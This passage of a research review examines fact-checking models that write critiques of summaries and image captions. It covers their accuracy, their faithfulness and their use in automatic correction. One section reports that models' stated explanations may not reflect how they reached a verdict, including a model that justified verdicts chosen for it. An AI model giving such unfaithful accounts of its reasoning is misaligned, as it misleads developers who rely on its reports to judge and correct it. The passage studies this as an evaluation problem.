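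The reward and the filters improved the ratings of the explanations. GPT-4.1 scored each explanation from 1 to 5 for readability, helpfulness and informativeness, and Si and colleagues converted the scores to percentages. FaithLens averaged 90.4%, GPT-5.2 94.4% and GPT-4o 84.1%. Three students also compared 120 pairs of explanations from FaithLens and GPT-4o. They found FaithLens's more informative in 47% of pairs and less informative in 12%, with ties in the rest, but slightly preferred GPT-4o's for readability.

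None of the three criteria directly measures whether an explanation is true. *HalluScope* comes closer by having people rate whether an explanation identifies the real cause of an error. GPT-4.1 rated FaithLens's explanations only when they accompanied correct verdicts, so the ratings don't cover what FaithLens writes when it flags a correct claim.

Ratings may not detect leakage either. When Hase and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate explanations, the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer. If GPT-4.1 rates explanations the same way, it will rate them higher for stating their verdicts.

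### Other judges that write a critique first

Much of the earlier evidence comes from reward models for chatbots, which usually give an answer only a numerical score. In *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024) had the model write a critique of an answer before scoring it.

They built the model in three steps. First, Llama-3 learned to imitate critiques by Llama-3.1-405B, a much larger model. Then the trained model wrote its own critiques of the same answers. Finally, it learned to score each answer after reading its own critique. For a question $x$, a better answer $y^+$ and a worse one $y^-$, with critiques $c^+$ and $c^-$, the scoring part of the training minimizes

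$$-\log \sigma\big(R(x, y^+, c^+) - R(x, y^-, c^-)\big),$$

where $R$ is the score and $\sigma$ converts a difference in scores into a probability. A difference of 2, for example, corresponds to a probability of 0.88 that the first answer is better.

On RewardBench, a test of whether a model prefers the better of two answers, writing critiques improved accuracy by 4.65 percentage points for the 8-billion-parameter version and 5.84 for the 70-billion-parameter version. However, the models with critiques learned Llama-3.1-405B's reasons for preferring an answer as well as the preferences that the models without critiques learned. A fairer control would be a model trained to write the same critiques but score answers without using them.

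Ankner and colleagues show that the content of the critiques affects the scores. Accuracy dropped considerably when they trained the model to score answers using the large model's critiques but tested it using its own.

Bad critiques can make verdicts worse. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) trained reward models with critiques from models of different strengths. A 7-billion-parameter reward model scored 54.5% on reasoning questions without critiques, 75.0% with critiques from GPT-4 Turbo and 43.1% with critiques from the much weaker LLaMA2-7B-Chat. A 35-billion-parameter reward model scored 71.8% without critiques and 73.9% with the LLaMA2 critiques, so bad critiques may do less harm to stronger reward models.

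These models judged which answer people would prefer, which is a different task from checking a claim against a source. The evidence on factuality is mixed. Peisakhovsky and colleagues got better yes-or-no labels by having models list a summary's errors first. But in Zhang and colleagues' comparison of prompts, giving the verdict before the critique was more accurate in five of eight settings. ClearCheck is a checker with the same base model as FaithLens, and its developers found that reasoning first made no difference to the results, as Si and colleagues mention in their appendix.

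Hase and colleagues found similar results in 2020. They tried four ways of training a small model, T5-Base, on human explanations, and none changed its accuracy significantly.

In their 2026 benchmark of factual errors, Qiu and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with and without reasoning. On one of the two sets of texts, reasoning helped the models locate and correct errors. On the other, it raised recall and made the models answer "uncertain" less often. Fewer "uncertain" answers are useful only if the models are right, and they can cause problems for developers who need to keep false flags rare.

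### When false flags must be rare

Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, examined this problem in two tasks: detecting unsafe text and detecting answers that their source documents don't support. They ran each model with and without reasoning, and both times read its confidence from the probabilities of the two labels, such as "PASS" and "FAIL".

Besides accuracy, they measured recall at a fixed false positive rate. To find recall at 1%, they raised the threshold until the checker flagged no more than 1 in 100 correct answers, then measured the share of incorrect answers it still caught. The table gives average percentages over several datasets.

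| Model and task | Reasoning | Accuracy | Recall at 1% | Recall at 3% | Recall at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lynx-8B, unsupported answers | Yes | 83.0 | 35.4 | 53.0 | 60.5 |
| Lynx-8B, unsupported answers | No | 71.9 | 46.5 | 53.8 | 59.0 |
| QwQ-32B, unsupported answers | Yes | 85.8 | 39.2 | 62.0 | 69.1 |
| QwQ-32B, unsupported answers | No | 81.4 | 51.8 | 61.6 | 65.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, unsafe text | Yes | 80.6 | 13.8 | 32.2 | 46.0 |
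| Llama-3-8B, unsafe text | No | 76.9 | 40.0 | 54.8 | 62.6 |

Reasoning improved accuracy in every case but lowered recall when only 1% of correct answers could be wrongly flagged. For unsupported answers, this drop had mostly disappeared when the limit was 3%. The result for Lynx-8B is especially surprising because its developers trained it to reason before answering, so turning reasoning off should have made it worse.

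Developers might care about the 1% column because most flags can be false when few answers are wrong. Suppose that 300 of 10,000 answers are wrong and that Lynx-8B performs as well as it did in the tests. With reasoning and its default threshold, it flags 17.3% of correct answers and 82.9% of wrong ones. It therefore raises about 1,680 false flags and catches 249 errors, so only 13% of its flags are right. With a threshold that limits false flags to 1% of correct answers, it raises 97 false flags and catches about 106 errors with reasoning or 139 without.

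Recall drops because reasoning pushes the model's confidence toward 0 or 1, even when the model is wrong. Chegini and colleagues interrupted models at different points in their reasoning to read the probabilities. In one example, the probability a model assigned to a harmless text being unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned.

A checker might wrongly flag 3 of 100 correct claims. If it gives all three a score of 0.99, a developer who can accept only one false flag in 100 must set the threshold above 0.99, and the checker then misses every real error that scores 0.99 or lower. If the three false flags instead score between 0.6 and 0.7, a threshold of 0.75 removes them and the checker still catches most of the real errors.

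ROC-AUC can hide this effect because it averages over all thresholds. Lynx-8B had a higher ROC-AUC with reasoning (0.88) than without (0.84), even though it caught fewer errors with reasoning at the strictest setting. For FaithLens's verdicts, Si and colleagues report only macro-F1, which also can't show how a checker would perform under a strict limit on false flags.

Reasoning doesn't always lower recall at a 1% false-positive rate. On a set of questions about COVID-19, QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of unsupported answers with reasoning and 26.6% without. With reasoning, it flagged only 2.4% of correct answers at its default threshold, so the threshold needed little adjustment. Reasoning can therefore help under a strict limit if it leads to few mistaken flags at the default threshold.

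Asking a model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 works worse than reading the label probabilities. On several safety datasets, QwQ-32B's stated confidence gave a recall of zero at 1%. Models give only a few different numbers, so there may be no threshold that separates real errors from false flags.

A better remedy is to average scores. A checker that reasons before its verdict bases its score on a single piece of reasoning, but it could have reasoned differently. The probability that takes every possible piece of reasoning into account is

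$$P(y \mid doc, c) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid doc, c)\,P(y \mid doc, c, r).$$

If a model argues that a claim is wrong in six of ten attempts and right in the other four, and is 99% sure of its conclusion each time, each attempt gives a probability of either 0.99 or 0.01 that the claim is wrong. The average is about 0.6. Ankner and colleagues averaged scores over several critiques in this way, but accuracy rose by at most 0.7 percentage points, and only on reasoning questions.

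Chegini and colleagues averaged only two scores, one with reasoning and one without, which takes less computation. On the COVID-19 questions, this raised QwQ-32B's recall at 1% to 79.2%, higher than either score alone. On the other sets of questions, the average about matched or beat the better of the two methods in both accuracy and recall at 1%. A developer could use the average to decide which claims to flag and still show users the model's written reasoning.

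## How often the critiques are right

Apollo 11 lifted off on July 16, 1969, carrying Neil Armstrong, 38, and Buzz Aldrin, 39, who landed on the Moon four days later. Peisakhovsky and colleagues give an example of a summary that lists both men as 39 and dates the landing to July 16. Suppose a checker rejects this summary and writes, "Armstrong was 38, not 39."

This critique is accurate, because the summary does contain that error, but it is incomplete without the landing date. It may also be unfaithful to the model's reasoning, meaning that it doesn't reflect why the checker rejected the summary. That would be the case if only the date affected the verdict. Most of the evidence is about accuracy, and very little is about faithfulness.

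### Human ratings of VNLI-Critique

Gordon and colleagues took sentences from DOCCI-Critique and M-HalDetect that people had already judged wrong, and asked VNLI-Critique and five general models to explain the errors. Five people saw each critique with its image and sentence, and rated it "correct", "incorrect", "neutral" or "nothing to assess". The table gives the percentage of critiques that they rated correct.

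| Model | DOCCI-Critique | M-HalDetect |
|---|---|---|
| VNLI-Critique | 73.39 | 79.33 |
| GPT-4o | 73.10 | 78.77 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 64.91 | 79.89 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 45.03 | 58.10 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 44.15 | 62.57 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 35.96 | 48.04 |

The percentages are consistent with samples of 342 sentences from DOCCI-Critique and 179 from M-HalDetect. If so, VNLI-Critique wrote 251 correct critiques on DOCCI-Critique and GPT-4o wrote 250. On M-HalDetect, Gemini wrote 143, VNLI-Critique 142 and GPT-4o 141. The margin of error for samples of this size is about 5 or 6 percentage points, so these differences are too small to show which model is better.

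VNLI-Critique's tie with GPT-4o is a good result for a model with 10 billion parameters. But VNLI-Critique was trained on rationales that annotators wrote under the same protocol, and GPT-4o wasn't. That training gave VNLI-Critique a clear lead in verdicts on DOCCI-Critique but no measurable lead in critiques.

The raters judged whether a critique was correct, which doesn't require it to be complete. In one example, a caption describes a half-peeled banana with its exposed end resting on a light bulb. The critique says that the banana isn't peeled and that a rock rests on a spoon balanced on the banana, but it doesn't mention the light bulb. A rater could reasonably call this critique correct, but an editor who relied on it might leave the light bulb in the caption.

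The main limit of the study is that every sentence contained an error. In ordinary use, VNLI-Critique also has to explain its false flags, which made up 15% of its flags on DetailCaps-4870 and 24% on PixelProse. If the ratings carry over to those collections, and every critique of a correct sentence is wrong, the share of all its critiques that are right is somewhere between

$$0.76 \times 0.734 \approx 0.56 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.85 \times 0.793 \approx 0.67.$$

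The ratings also don't show how many errors VNLI-Critique would both catch and explain. The sample probably includes sentences that it would have passed, in which case it would never have written a critique. If $R$ is the share of errors that a checker catches, and $E$ is the share that it can explain when told that there is an error, the share $J$ that it both catches and explains satisfies

$$R + E - 1 \le J \le \min(R, E).$$

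With $R = 0.80$ and $E = 0.73$, $J$ could be anywhere from 0.53 to 0.73. To narrow this range, researchers have to score each example's verdict and explanation together.

### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

Laban, Kryściński and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs as Factual Reasoners*, looked at what models wrote when they correctly rejected a summary. They used 125 sentences from news summaries, each with a planted error in a date, name, number, pronoun or negation. Annotators sorted more than 3,600 explanations from 16 models into five classes. One summary refers to the television presenter Mary Berry as "he", and the explanations of that error show the differences:

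- **Entirely correct:** GPT-4 pointed out the wrong pronoun and nothing else.
- **Partially correct:** Claude v1.3 pointed out the pronoun, but also objected to the statement that Berry cited loyalty to the BBC, which the article supports.
- **Incorrect:** Alpaca-13B wrote that the article doesn't mention Berry leaving the show, which it does.
- **Unrelated:** LLaMA-13B quoted a sentence about the show changing channels.
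- **No explanation:** An early GPT-3 model just answered "No".

Nine of the 16 models gave entirely correct explanations less than 10% of the time. Only GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and Bard did so more than half the time. The models had judged all of these summaries correctly, so scoring only their verdicts would have marked every answer as correct.

Laban and colleagues also found that better verdicts don't necessarily come with better explanations. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a higher balanced accuracy than Claude v1.3 with four of the five kinds of prompt, but gave only about half as many correct explanations. Its accuracy was higher mainly because it passed more of the correct summaries (87% against 72%). Claude caught more of the errors (about 84% against 78% on average), which makes the contrast a little less striking, but that 6-point difference is much smaller than the difference in correct explanations.

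SummExecEdit, a benchmark from December 2024, scores detection and explanation together. A language model chooses a phrase in a correct summary and a replacement that makes the summary false, and a program makes the change. Each edited summary therefore has one known error, so the benchmark's designers know what a correct explanation should identify. These edits are harder to spot than those in Laban and colleagues' benchmark SummEdits, where GPT-4 reached 82.4% on detection.

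The best joint score on SummExecEdit was 0.49. The model behind it scored 0.67 on detection and 0.73 on explanation, and the joint score is the product of the two. The same multiplication shows how differently two other models behaved:

| Model | Detection | Explanation | Product | Errors caught per 1,000 | Explained correctly | Explained wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.872 | 0.309 | 0.27 | 872 | 269 | 603 |
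| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.431 | 0.893 | 0.38 | 431 | 385 | 46 |

Llama is about twice as good as Gemini at detecting summaries with errors, but most of its explanations are wrong, and it explains fewer errors correctly than Gemini does. This is probably because Llama rejects summaries readily, often without finding the actual error, while Gemini seems to reject a summary only when it has found something specific. Llama might be better for discarding suspicious summaries, and Gemini for telling an editor what to change.

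### Newer models

*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest replication with newer models. Seven models each chose the better of two answers to a question and gave a brief reason. One answer contained a planted flaw, such as an invented fact, a reversed conclusion, an overstated claim or a missing qualification. When a model chose correctly, another model judged whether the reason identified the flaw or just restated the choice. The table covers 245 difficult items.

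| Model | Correct choices with a good reason (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.7 | 75–100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.7 | 57–100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.3 | 50–100 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.0 | 25–100 |
| GPT-4o | 66.7 | 33–100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.2 | 23–77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.4 | 11–78 |

The intervals are too wide to rank the models with much confidence. Their widths are consistent with samples of only about 4 to 13 reasons per model. The safest conclusion is that models from 2025 still sometimes choose correctly but give a reason that misses the flaw.

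GPT-4o-mini gave good reasons for three-quarters of the items it got right, but it got few right, so the two scores should be read together. Li and colleagues multiply them to estimate that it gave both a correct choice and a good reason for 20.3% of the items, compared with 76.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Choosing between two answers is easier in one respect than checking a caption, because one of the answers is certain to be worse and a random guess is right half the time. GPT-5 had middling scores for explaining caption errors in Gao and colleagues' test, as did GPT-5.4 for correcting errors in Qiu and colleagues' benchmark. These scores also suggest that explaining errors remains a weakness, but neither test used the newest models available in late 2026.

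### How critiques go wrong

The wrong explanations on SummExecEdit were of four kinds. The most common, at 45.4%, pointed to a part of the summary unrelated to the planted error. Some identified the error but also included a false or irrelevant criticism. Others cited an omission from the summary or were too vague to identify the problem.

These faults have different consequences. If the critique blames the wrong part, an editor will change something that was right and keep the error. If it identifies the error but adds another complaint, the editor will fix the error but may damage another detail. A vague critique wastes the editor's time but is less likely to lead to a bad edit. Laban and colleagues similarly consider giving no explanation safer than giving a false one. MPT-7B-Chat and text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, gave about the same share of correct explanations (21% and 24%),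 but when they failed, the OpenAI model was much more likely to give no explanation, while MPT was more likely to give a false one.

*CANDY* (2025), a benchmark for checking Chinese misinformation, uses finer categories. Some cover faulty reasoning, such as an explanation that contradicts itself or overgeneralizes. Others cover factual errors, such as evidence the model made up. Another covers explanations that are too cautious to be informative, which a test of accuracy alone could miss because they may contain no false statements.

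False complaints become more common when a prompt says that there are errors to find. Peisakhovsky and colleagues tested this on summaries that really were inconsistent, so the hint was always true:

| Model | Precision, no hint | Precision, with hint | Recall, no hint | Recall, with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
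| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

The hint lowered precision by 7 or 8 points for three of the four models and hardly raised recall. Only GPT-4o found noticeably more errors. VNLI-Critique's critique prompt contains the same kind of hint, but the model was trained on examples with that prompt and may handle it better.

The table also shows that the critiques are less complete than their human ratings might suggest. Even with a true hint, the best model found only two-thirds of the errors. Its critiques were usually right about the errors they named, but an editor who fixed only those errors would leave many others in the summaries. Some critiques were wrong because a model read too literally and treated a harmless change of wording as an error. Others mentioned something that was in neither the source nor the summary.

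### Grading critiques automatically

Human ratings are too slow and expensive to test a critic often, so researchers usually have a language model grade the critiques. The results depend heavily on the information the grader is given.

Without a reference explanation, the grader has to find the error itself. To judge the critique "The motorcycle is in the middle of the street", it has to work out from the photograph where the motorcycle is. It may fail for the same reason the critic did, or accept the critique because it sounds reasonable.

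*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) shows how lenient such graders can be. Three models, including GPT-6 Luna, read explanations of why a system had denied a request and rated from 1 to 5 whether each explanation's reasons were true. They gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5. An exact check tested whether changing the facts an explanation named would get the request allowed. The correctness ratings barely separated the explanations that passed this check from those that failed, with ROC-AUCs of 0.56 to 0.62.

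The same models did much better with a more specific question. Asked to rate whether changing exactly those facts would get the request allowed, GPT-6 Luna reached a ROC-AUC of 0.97 and Gemma-4-31B reached 0.92. Qwen3.8-27B reached only 0.67, so the question helps only if the grader is good enough to answer it. The equivalent for a critique would be to ask whether the suggested change would make the sentence match the image, rather than whether the critique is correct.

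A lenient grader makes a critic look better than it is. Let $p$ be the true share of correct critiques, $s$ the share of correct critiques that the grader passes, and $f$ the share of wrong critiques that it passes. The share that it passes overall is

$$q = sp + f(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

Suppose that half of a critic's critiques are right, and that the grader passes 95% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones. It then passes 87.5% of all the critiques. Researchers who know $s$ and $f$ can use the second formula to recover the true 50%, but the denominator is only 0.15, so an error of 1 percentage point in $q$ changes the estimate by almost 7 points.

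Graders tend to agree more with people when given a reference explanation, because they only have to decide whether two sentences describe the same error. They don't need to inspect the source, and a fluent but false critique is less likely to mislead them. The GPT-4o judge in Peisakhovsky and colleagues' benchmark, which matched critiques to a list of known errors, agreed closely with people. The graders in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* agreed with people much less, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

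Including examples of an expert's explanations in the prompt might also help. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) had models judge whether passages from court cases were sufficient to explain the outcome. Without examples, one model, Gemma, agreed very poorly with a legal expert. When the prompt included some of the expert's explanations, agreement was fair in nearly every setting (a kappa of 0.2 to 0.4). But the test covered only 30 documents, and the confidence intervals were too wide for the agreement scores to be reliable.

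Li and colleagues' grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed with a human annotator on 91.7% of 120 reasons (a kappa of 0.83), though the annotator could see the grader's decisions, which may have raised the agreement. The grader was stricter than the annotator. It accepted none of the reasons that the annotator rejected, but it rejected 12.8% of those that the annotator accepted, mostly when the flaw was an omission. The scores in the table of newer models are therefore probably somewhat too low.

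Grading against a reference can also fail when the reference is incomplete or vague. If it records only one of two errors, a critique that correctly names the other will count as wrong. This is less likely on SummExecEdit, where each summary has a single planted error, than on captions with several natural errors. As an example of a vague reference, the longest human rationale about the number of flamingos gives the count as at least ten. A grader with only this reference couldn't determine that "There are eleven" is right and "There are fourteen" is wrong, since both are consistent with it.

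### Whether a critique reports the checker's reasons

A critique could be convincing and score perfectly for accuracy and completeness without describing how the model reached its answer. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can*, distinguish faithfulness to the model's reasoning from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people.

VNLI-Critique's critiques may not reflect the reasons for its verdicts, because it generates each critique in a separate run. The only information about the verdict in that run's prompt is that the sentence "is considered inaccurate". The prompt would be the same if the verdict had come from another model or a person, or had been chosen at random.

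The verdicts in the rating study came from human annotators, and VNLI-Critique, GPT-4o and the other models explained the errors those annotators had found. The critiques therefore couldn't have reported a checker's grounds for the verdicts. More than 70% of VNLI-Critique's critiques were still right, because the model could find errors in the images. That ability is useful, but it is different from reporting its own reasoning.

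The verdict and the critique may still often have the same basis, since both come from the same parameters and the same image. If the model represents the motorcycle as being in the middle of the street, that information could lead it to answer "No" and also appear in the critique. The connection is least certain when a sentence contains several errors, as in the Apollo summary, or when the verdict wrongly flags a correct sentence.

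Researchers could test the connection by correcting the detail that the critique names and running the checker again. If $h$ is the original sentence and $h'$ is the corrected one, the effect on the verdict for an image $i$ is

$$\Delta = P(\text{No} \mid i, h) - P(\text{No} \mid i, h').$$

A large $\Delta$ would be evidence that the detail mattered to the verdict. If the checker's probability of "No" for the motorcycle sentence falls from 0.9 to 0.2 once the motorcycle is in the middle of the street, the critique probably named something the verdict depended on. If it stays at 0.9, the verdict probably depended on something else as well, or instead. The test works best on sentences with a single error, because a sentence with a second error should still get a "No".

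Evidence on stated reasoning in other models is mixed. In Devasier's experiment, LLaDA often justified a wrong verdict that the experimenter had chosen, so its stated reasons could not have produced the verdict. However, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that a model's explanations help a second model predict how the first will answer altered questions, so they must contain some information about the first model's behavior.

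An explanation that agrees with a model's verdict may still be false, and the model may not have used it to reach that verdict. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had 12 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge pairs of answers in seven languages and explain their preferences. They used a natural language inference model to identify which answer each explanation favored, then compared this with the judge's verdict and with human preferences. Judges could give explanations that supported their own verdicts even when people disagreed with them.

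Measuring faithfulness from the text of an explanation is even harder. Sahoo and colleagues tried it with Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. They scored explanations higher for repeating words from the question, containing the model's answer, having steps that share words, and using words such as "because". The model averaged 4.32 out of 5. But someone who had never seen the model could write an explanation with all these features, so the score is weak evidence of what the model did.

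Whether a critique needs to explain why the model rejected a caption depends on what people use it for. An editor who wants to know what is wrong with the caption can check the critique against the photograph. If the photograph shows that the motorcycle is in the middle of the street, the editor can fix the sentence without knowing why the model rejected it.

Laban and colleagues examined 101 summaries that GPT-4 had judged inconsistent but the AggreFact benchmark labeled consistent. In 80 cases, an annotator found that GPT-4's explanation identified a real error that the original annotators had missed. The explanations were useful because people could check them against the articles, whether or not they described GPT-4's reasoning.

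Faithfulness matters most when someone wants to judge the checker itself. Suppose a checker rejects the motorcycle sentence because captions that mentioned wheelies were usually wrong in its training data, but its critique correctly states where the motorcycle is. A developer who read the critique would think the checker was good at judging positions. If the checker then rejected a correct caption about a wheelie, the developer would not know why. True critiques could hide the fault for a long time, because people tend to investigate a checker when it says something false.

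Critiques also accompany only the sentences that a checker rejects, so an editor has no critique to check when the answer is "Yes." Finding that most critiques are true might lead the editor to trust the "Yes" answers too, but their reliability depends on how the checker reaches its verdicts and how many errors it misses. Laban and colleagues, who used GPT-4's explanations successfully, acknowledge that when the model says a summary is consistent, a person still has to read the article to find out if it is right.

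## What a critique adds when the text is to be corrected

A human editor can check a critique against the photograph before changing the text. When a program makes the corrections, nobody does that check, so a false critique can make the text worse. Gordon and colleagues built such a program, Critic-and-Revise, to correct large collections of machine-written captions. Developers train captioning and image-generating models on collections like these, and the models can learn the captions' mistakes. One such collection, PixelProse, has 16.9 million captions, too many for people to correct by hand.

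### How Critic-and-Revise works

1. VNLI-Critique judges each sentence of a caption against the image.
2. It writes a critique of each sentence that it rejects.
3. Gemini 2.0 Flash, acting as the reviser, receives the rejected sentence and the critique. Its instructions are to fix the errors named in the critique while keeping the other relevant content and the style.
4. The rewritten sentences replace the originals in the caption.

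In an example from PixelProse, the image is an anime-style picture of a young man. VNLI-Critique rejected three sentences of the caption:

| What the caption claimed | Critique | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| He is looking at the viewer, with one hand on his chin and the other holding his jacket | His hands are not visible | He is looking at the viewer |
| The background is dark, with some light from the left | The light comes from the right | The background is dark, with some light from the right |
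| There is a quotation at the top of the image | The text is at the bottom | There is a quotation at the bottom of the image |

The critiques of the light and the quotation each include the correct fact, and the reviser replaces the error with it. The critique of the hands includes no correct fact because the image doesn't contain one, so the reviser deletes both claims about the hands.

Gordon and colleagues describe the reviser's input as the sentence and the critique, and don't mention the image. If the reviser can't see the image, anything new it writes about the picture has to come from the critique or from a guess. Information theory gives this a precise form. For an image $i$, an original sentence $h$, feedback $c$ and a revision $h'$,

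$$I(i; h' \mid h) \le I(i; c \mid h),$$

where $I$ measures, in bits, how much one thing reveals about another once $h$ is known. A yes-or-no label contains at most one bit. Among sentences that a checker has already flagged, the label is always "no" and contains nothing further.

A reviser with only the label can delete the sentence, make it vaguer or guess at a correction. Guessing might work for the direction of the light, since "right" is the obvious alternative to "left", but the reviser would first have to guess that the error was in the direction and not in the darkness of the background. A wrong count is harder to correct by guessing, because the reviser can't infer from "eight flamingos" that there are eleven.

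This argument depends on the critique containing the fix. "The light does not come from the left" would locate the error but not give the correct direction. Cen and colleagues found that critiques without fixes made worse training material. The argument is also weaker if the reviser can see the image and find the error on its own.

### Deleting errors instead of correcting them

Jain, Barkur and colleagues (2026), in *A Glance Is All You Need*, tested a pipeline called CapMAS, which uses true-or-false judgments and no critiques. A vision-language model writes five captions of an image, and a language model merges them into one and splits the result into short propositions. The vision-language model then judges each proposition true or false against the image. Finally, a language model receives the merged caption with lists of the propositions judged true and those judged false, and removes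 the latter from the caption.

CapMAS decides which propositions to keep by computing

$$s = -\log\big(\max(p_{\text{true}} - p_{\text{false}},\, \epsilon)\big),$$

where $p_{\text{true}}$ and $p_{\text{false}}$ are the probabilities of the two answers and $\epsilon$ is a tiny positive number. A proposition stays if its score is below a threshold. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a score of 0.22, while 0.6 and 0.4 give 1.61. A strict threshold can therefore remove a proposition that the model considers more likely true than false.

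For the anime picture, this method could remove "from the left", so the sentence would describe a dark background with some light. It would then be true but less informative than the one Critic-and-Revise produced.

Jain and colleagues compared CapMAS with ordinary captions from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In the table, precision is the share of a caption's propositions that GPT-4o judged true. Recall is the share of multiple-choice questions about the image that GPT-4o could answer from the caption alone.

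| | Ordinary captions | CapMAS |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.788 | 0.847 |
| Recall | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Average length in words | 348 | 190 |
| Seconds per image | 8.7 | 115.3 |

The deletions may have removed correct detail even though recall didn't change, because CapMAS also merges five captions, which may have added about as much correct detail as was lost. Many errors also survived. About 15% of the propositions in the final captions were false by this measure, and about 24% by another count in the same paper.

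Precision doesn't show whether errors were deleted or corrected. If a caption makes ten claims and two are wrong, deleting them leaves eight true claims and correcting them leaves ten, but precision is 1 either way. Gordon and colleagues' test has the same limitation. Their raters judged whether each revised sentence was accurate, so deleting the claim about the hands counted as much as correcting the one about the light. They don't report how many revisions were deletions.

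Removing errors from a description may also make it less complete. In *Beyond Seeing*, Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad (2026) trained LLaVA-1.5-7B to prefer better image descriptions over worse ones. On the AMBER benchmark, its hallucination rate fell from 35.9% to between 25.1% and 26.9%, depending on the training method. Its coverage of what the images contained also fell, from 51.7% to about 50%. They caution that the averages aren't enough to tell whether the models dropped correct details while avoiding false ones.

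Their work also shows how often rewriting fails. They had LLaVA rewrite descriptions that other models had rejected as training examples. GPT-4.1-mini, which judged the results, approved 244 of 473 rewrites in one setting and 746 of 1,063 in another. Alqahtani and colleagues warn that a rewrite can keep the original error, add a new one or remove something useful.

### How many sentences Critic-and-Revise repaired

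Gordon and colleagues had people judge the flagged sentences before and after revision. They also ran VNLI-Critique on the revised sentences. The table gives the percentage of sentences judged accurate.

| Judge | DetailCaps-4870, before | DetailCaps-4870, after | PixelProse, before | PixelProse, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 15 | 61 | 24 | 75 |
| VNLI-Critique | 0 | 64 | 0 | 61 |

Of every 100 flagged sentences from DetailCaps-4870, 15 were already right and 85 were wrong. Afterwards 61 were right, but this total doesn't show what happened to the original 15. If revision spoiled $b$ of them, the number of wrong sentences that it repaired is

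$$61 - (15 - b) = 46 + b, \qquad 0 \le b \le 15.$$

The pipeline therefore repaired between 46 and 61 of the 85 wrong sentences, or 54% to 72%. On PixelProse, the same calculation gives between 51 and 75 of 76.

The value of $b$ measures the harm done by false flags. If VNLI-Critique reports an error in a correct sentence, a reviser that can't see the image has little basis for rejecting the critique. Gordon and colleagues don't report $b$, but their raters' judgments of each sentence before and after revision should be enough to calculate it.

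If VNLI-Critique's critiques were correct as often as in the separate human ratings (73% to 79%), about 62 to 67 of the 85 wrong sentences would have received a correct critique. That is slightly more than the number repaired, which is plausible because a correct critique may mention only one of two errors, and the reviser may make its own mistake. The two numbers needn't match closely, however, because the ratings came from other captions and a wrong critique can still lead to a true sentence. For example, if the young man's hands were visible at his sides, the critique "his hands are not visible" would be false, but deleting the claims about his chin and jacket would still remove the error.

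After revision, 39 of the 100 sentences were still wrong. If accuracy were the only goal, deleting all 100 would be better, but that would also remove 15 correct sentences and every true detail in the other 85. Whether revising is better depends on how valuable those details are, and the study didn't measure how many remained after revision.

The gain of 46 percentage points also applies only to flagged sentences. If a checker flagged 20 of every 100 sentences in a collection, the gain would raise the accuracy of the whole collection by about 9 points, and any errors the checker missed would remain.

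Gordon and colleagues didn't test a reviser that received only the label. Their results are good evidence that the whole pipeline improves flagged sentences, but they don't show how much of the improvement comes from the critiques. A better experiment would give revisers the same flagged sentences with either a label, a critique without a fix, or a full critique, and test each version with and without the image. Raters would need to count the correct details that remained as well as the errors.

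VNLI-Critique's own scores add little, because it is judging revisions based on its own critiques. Its "before" scores are zero by definition, since these are the sentences it rejected. If it misjudges the direction of the light, it can put that mistake in its critique and then approve a revision that repeats it. Its 64% on DetailCaps-4870 is close to the human figure of 61%, but with those totals, as few as 25 sentences out of 100 could have been judged accurate by both. It is perhaps more interesting that VNLI-Critique still rejected over a third of the revisions, although the reviser had its critiques to work from.

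A similar pipeline produced much smaller gains. Zeng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Vision-Language Models with Ultra-Detailed Image Caption Generation*, trained a critic on about 120,000 comments that GPT-4o wrote using human-corrected captions. The critic comments on each short statement in a caption, and a language model uses the comments to rewrite the whole caption.

Inspectors compared captions of 411 images with reference captions. After rewriting, the share of captions at least as good as the reference on hallucination rose from 71.3% to 73.0%, a difference of about seven images. The share rose from 64.8% to 68.6% on completeness and fell from 99.5% to 97.8% on text quality. These changes are too small to be conclusive, but if the rise in completeness is real, the rewriting did more than delete errors.

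Two features of the experiment make the difference from Critic-and-Revise less surprising. Zeng and colleagues measured all captions, not just flagged sentences. The captioning model had also already trained on the human corrections, so it probably left fewer errors to fix.

Gordon and colleagues give another reason for writing critiques, one that holds even if critiques don't improve the corrections. A model could learn to output the corrected sentence directly, but developers would have no explanation of what it changed or why. Critiques let them see what kinds of mistakes a captioning model makes, which can help them improve it.

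### Corrections with human and model critiques

Researchers were already using critiques to correct text before Critic-and-Revise. *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback* (2024) describes a similar sequence for answers based on documents: detect errors, critique them and refine the answer. It counts a refinement as successful if

$$E(D, \hat r) > E(D, r),$$

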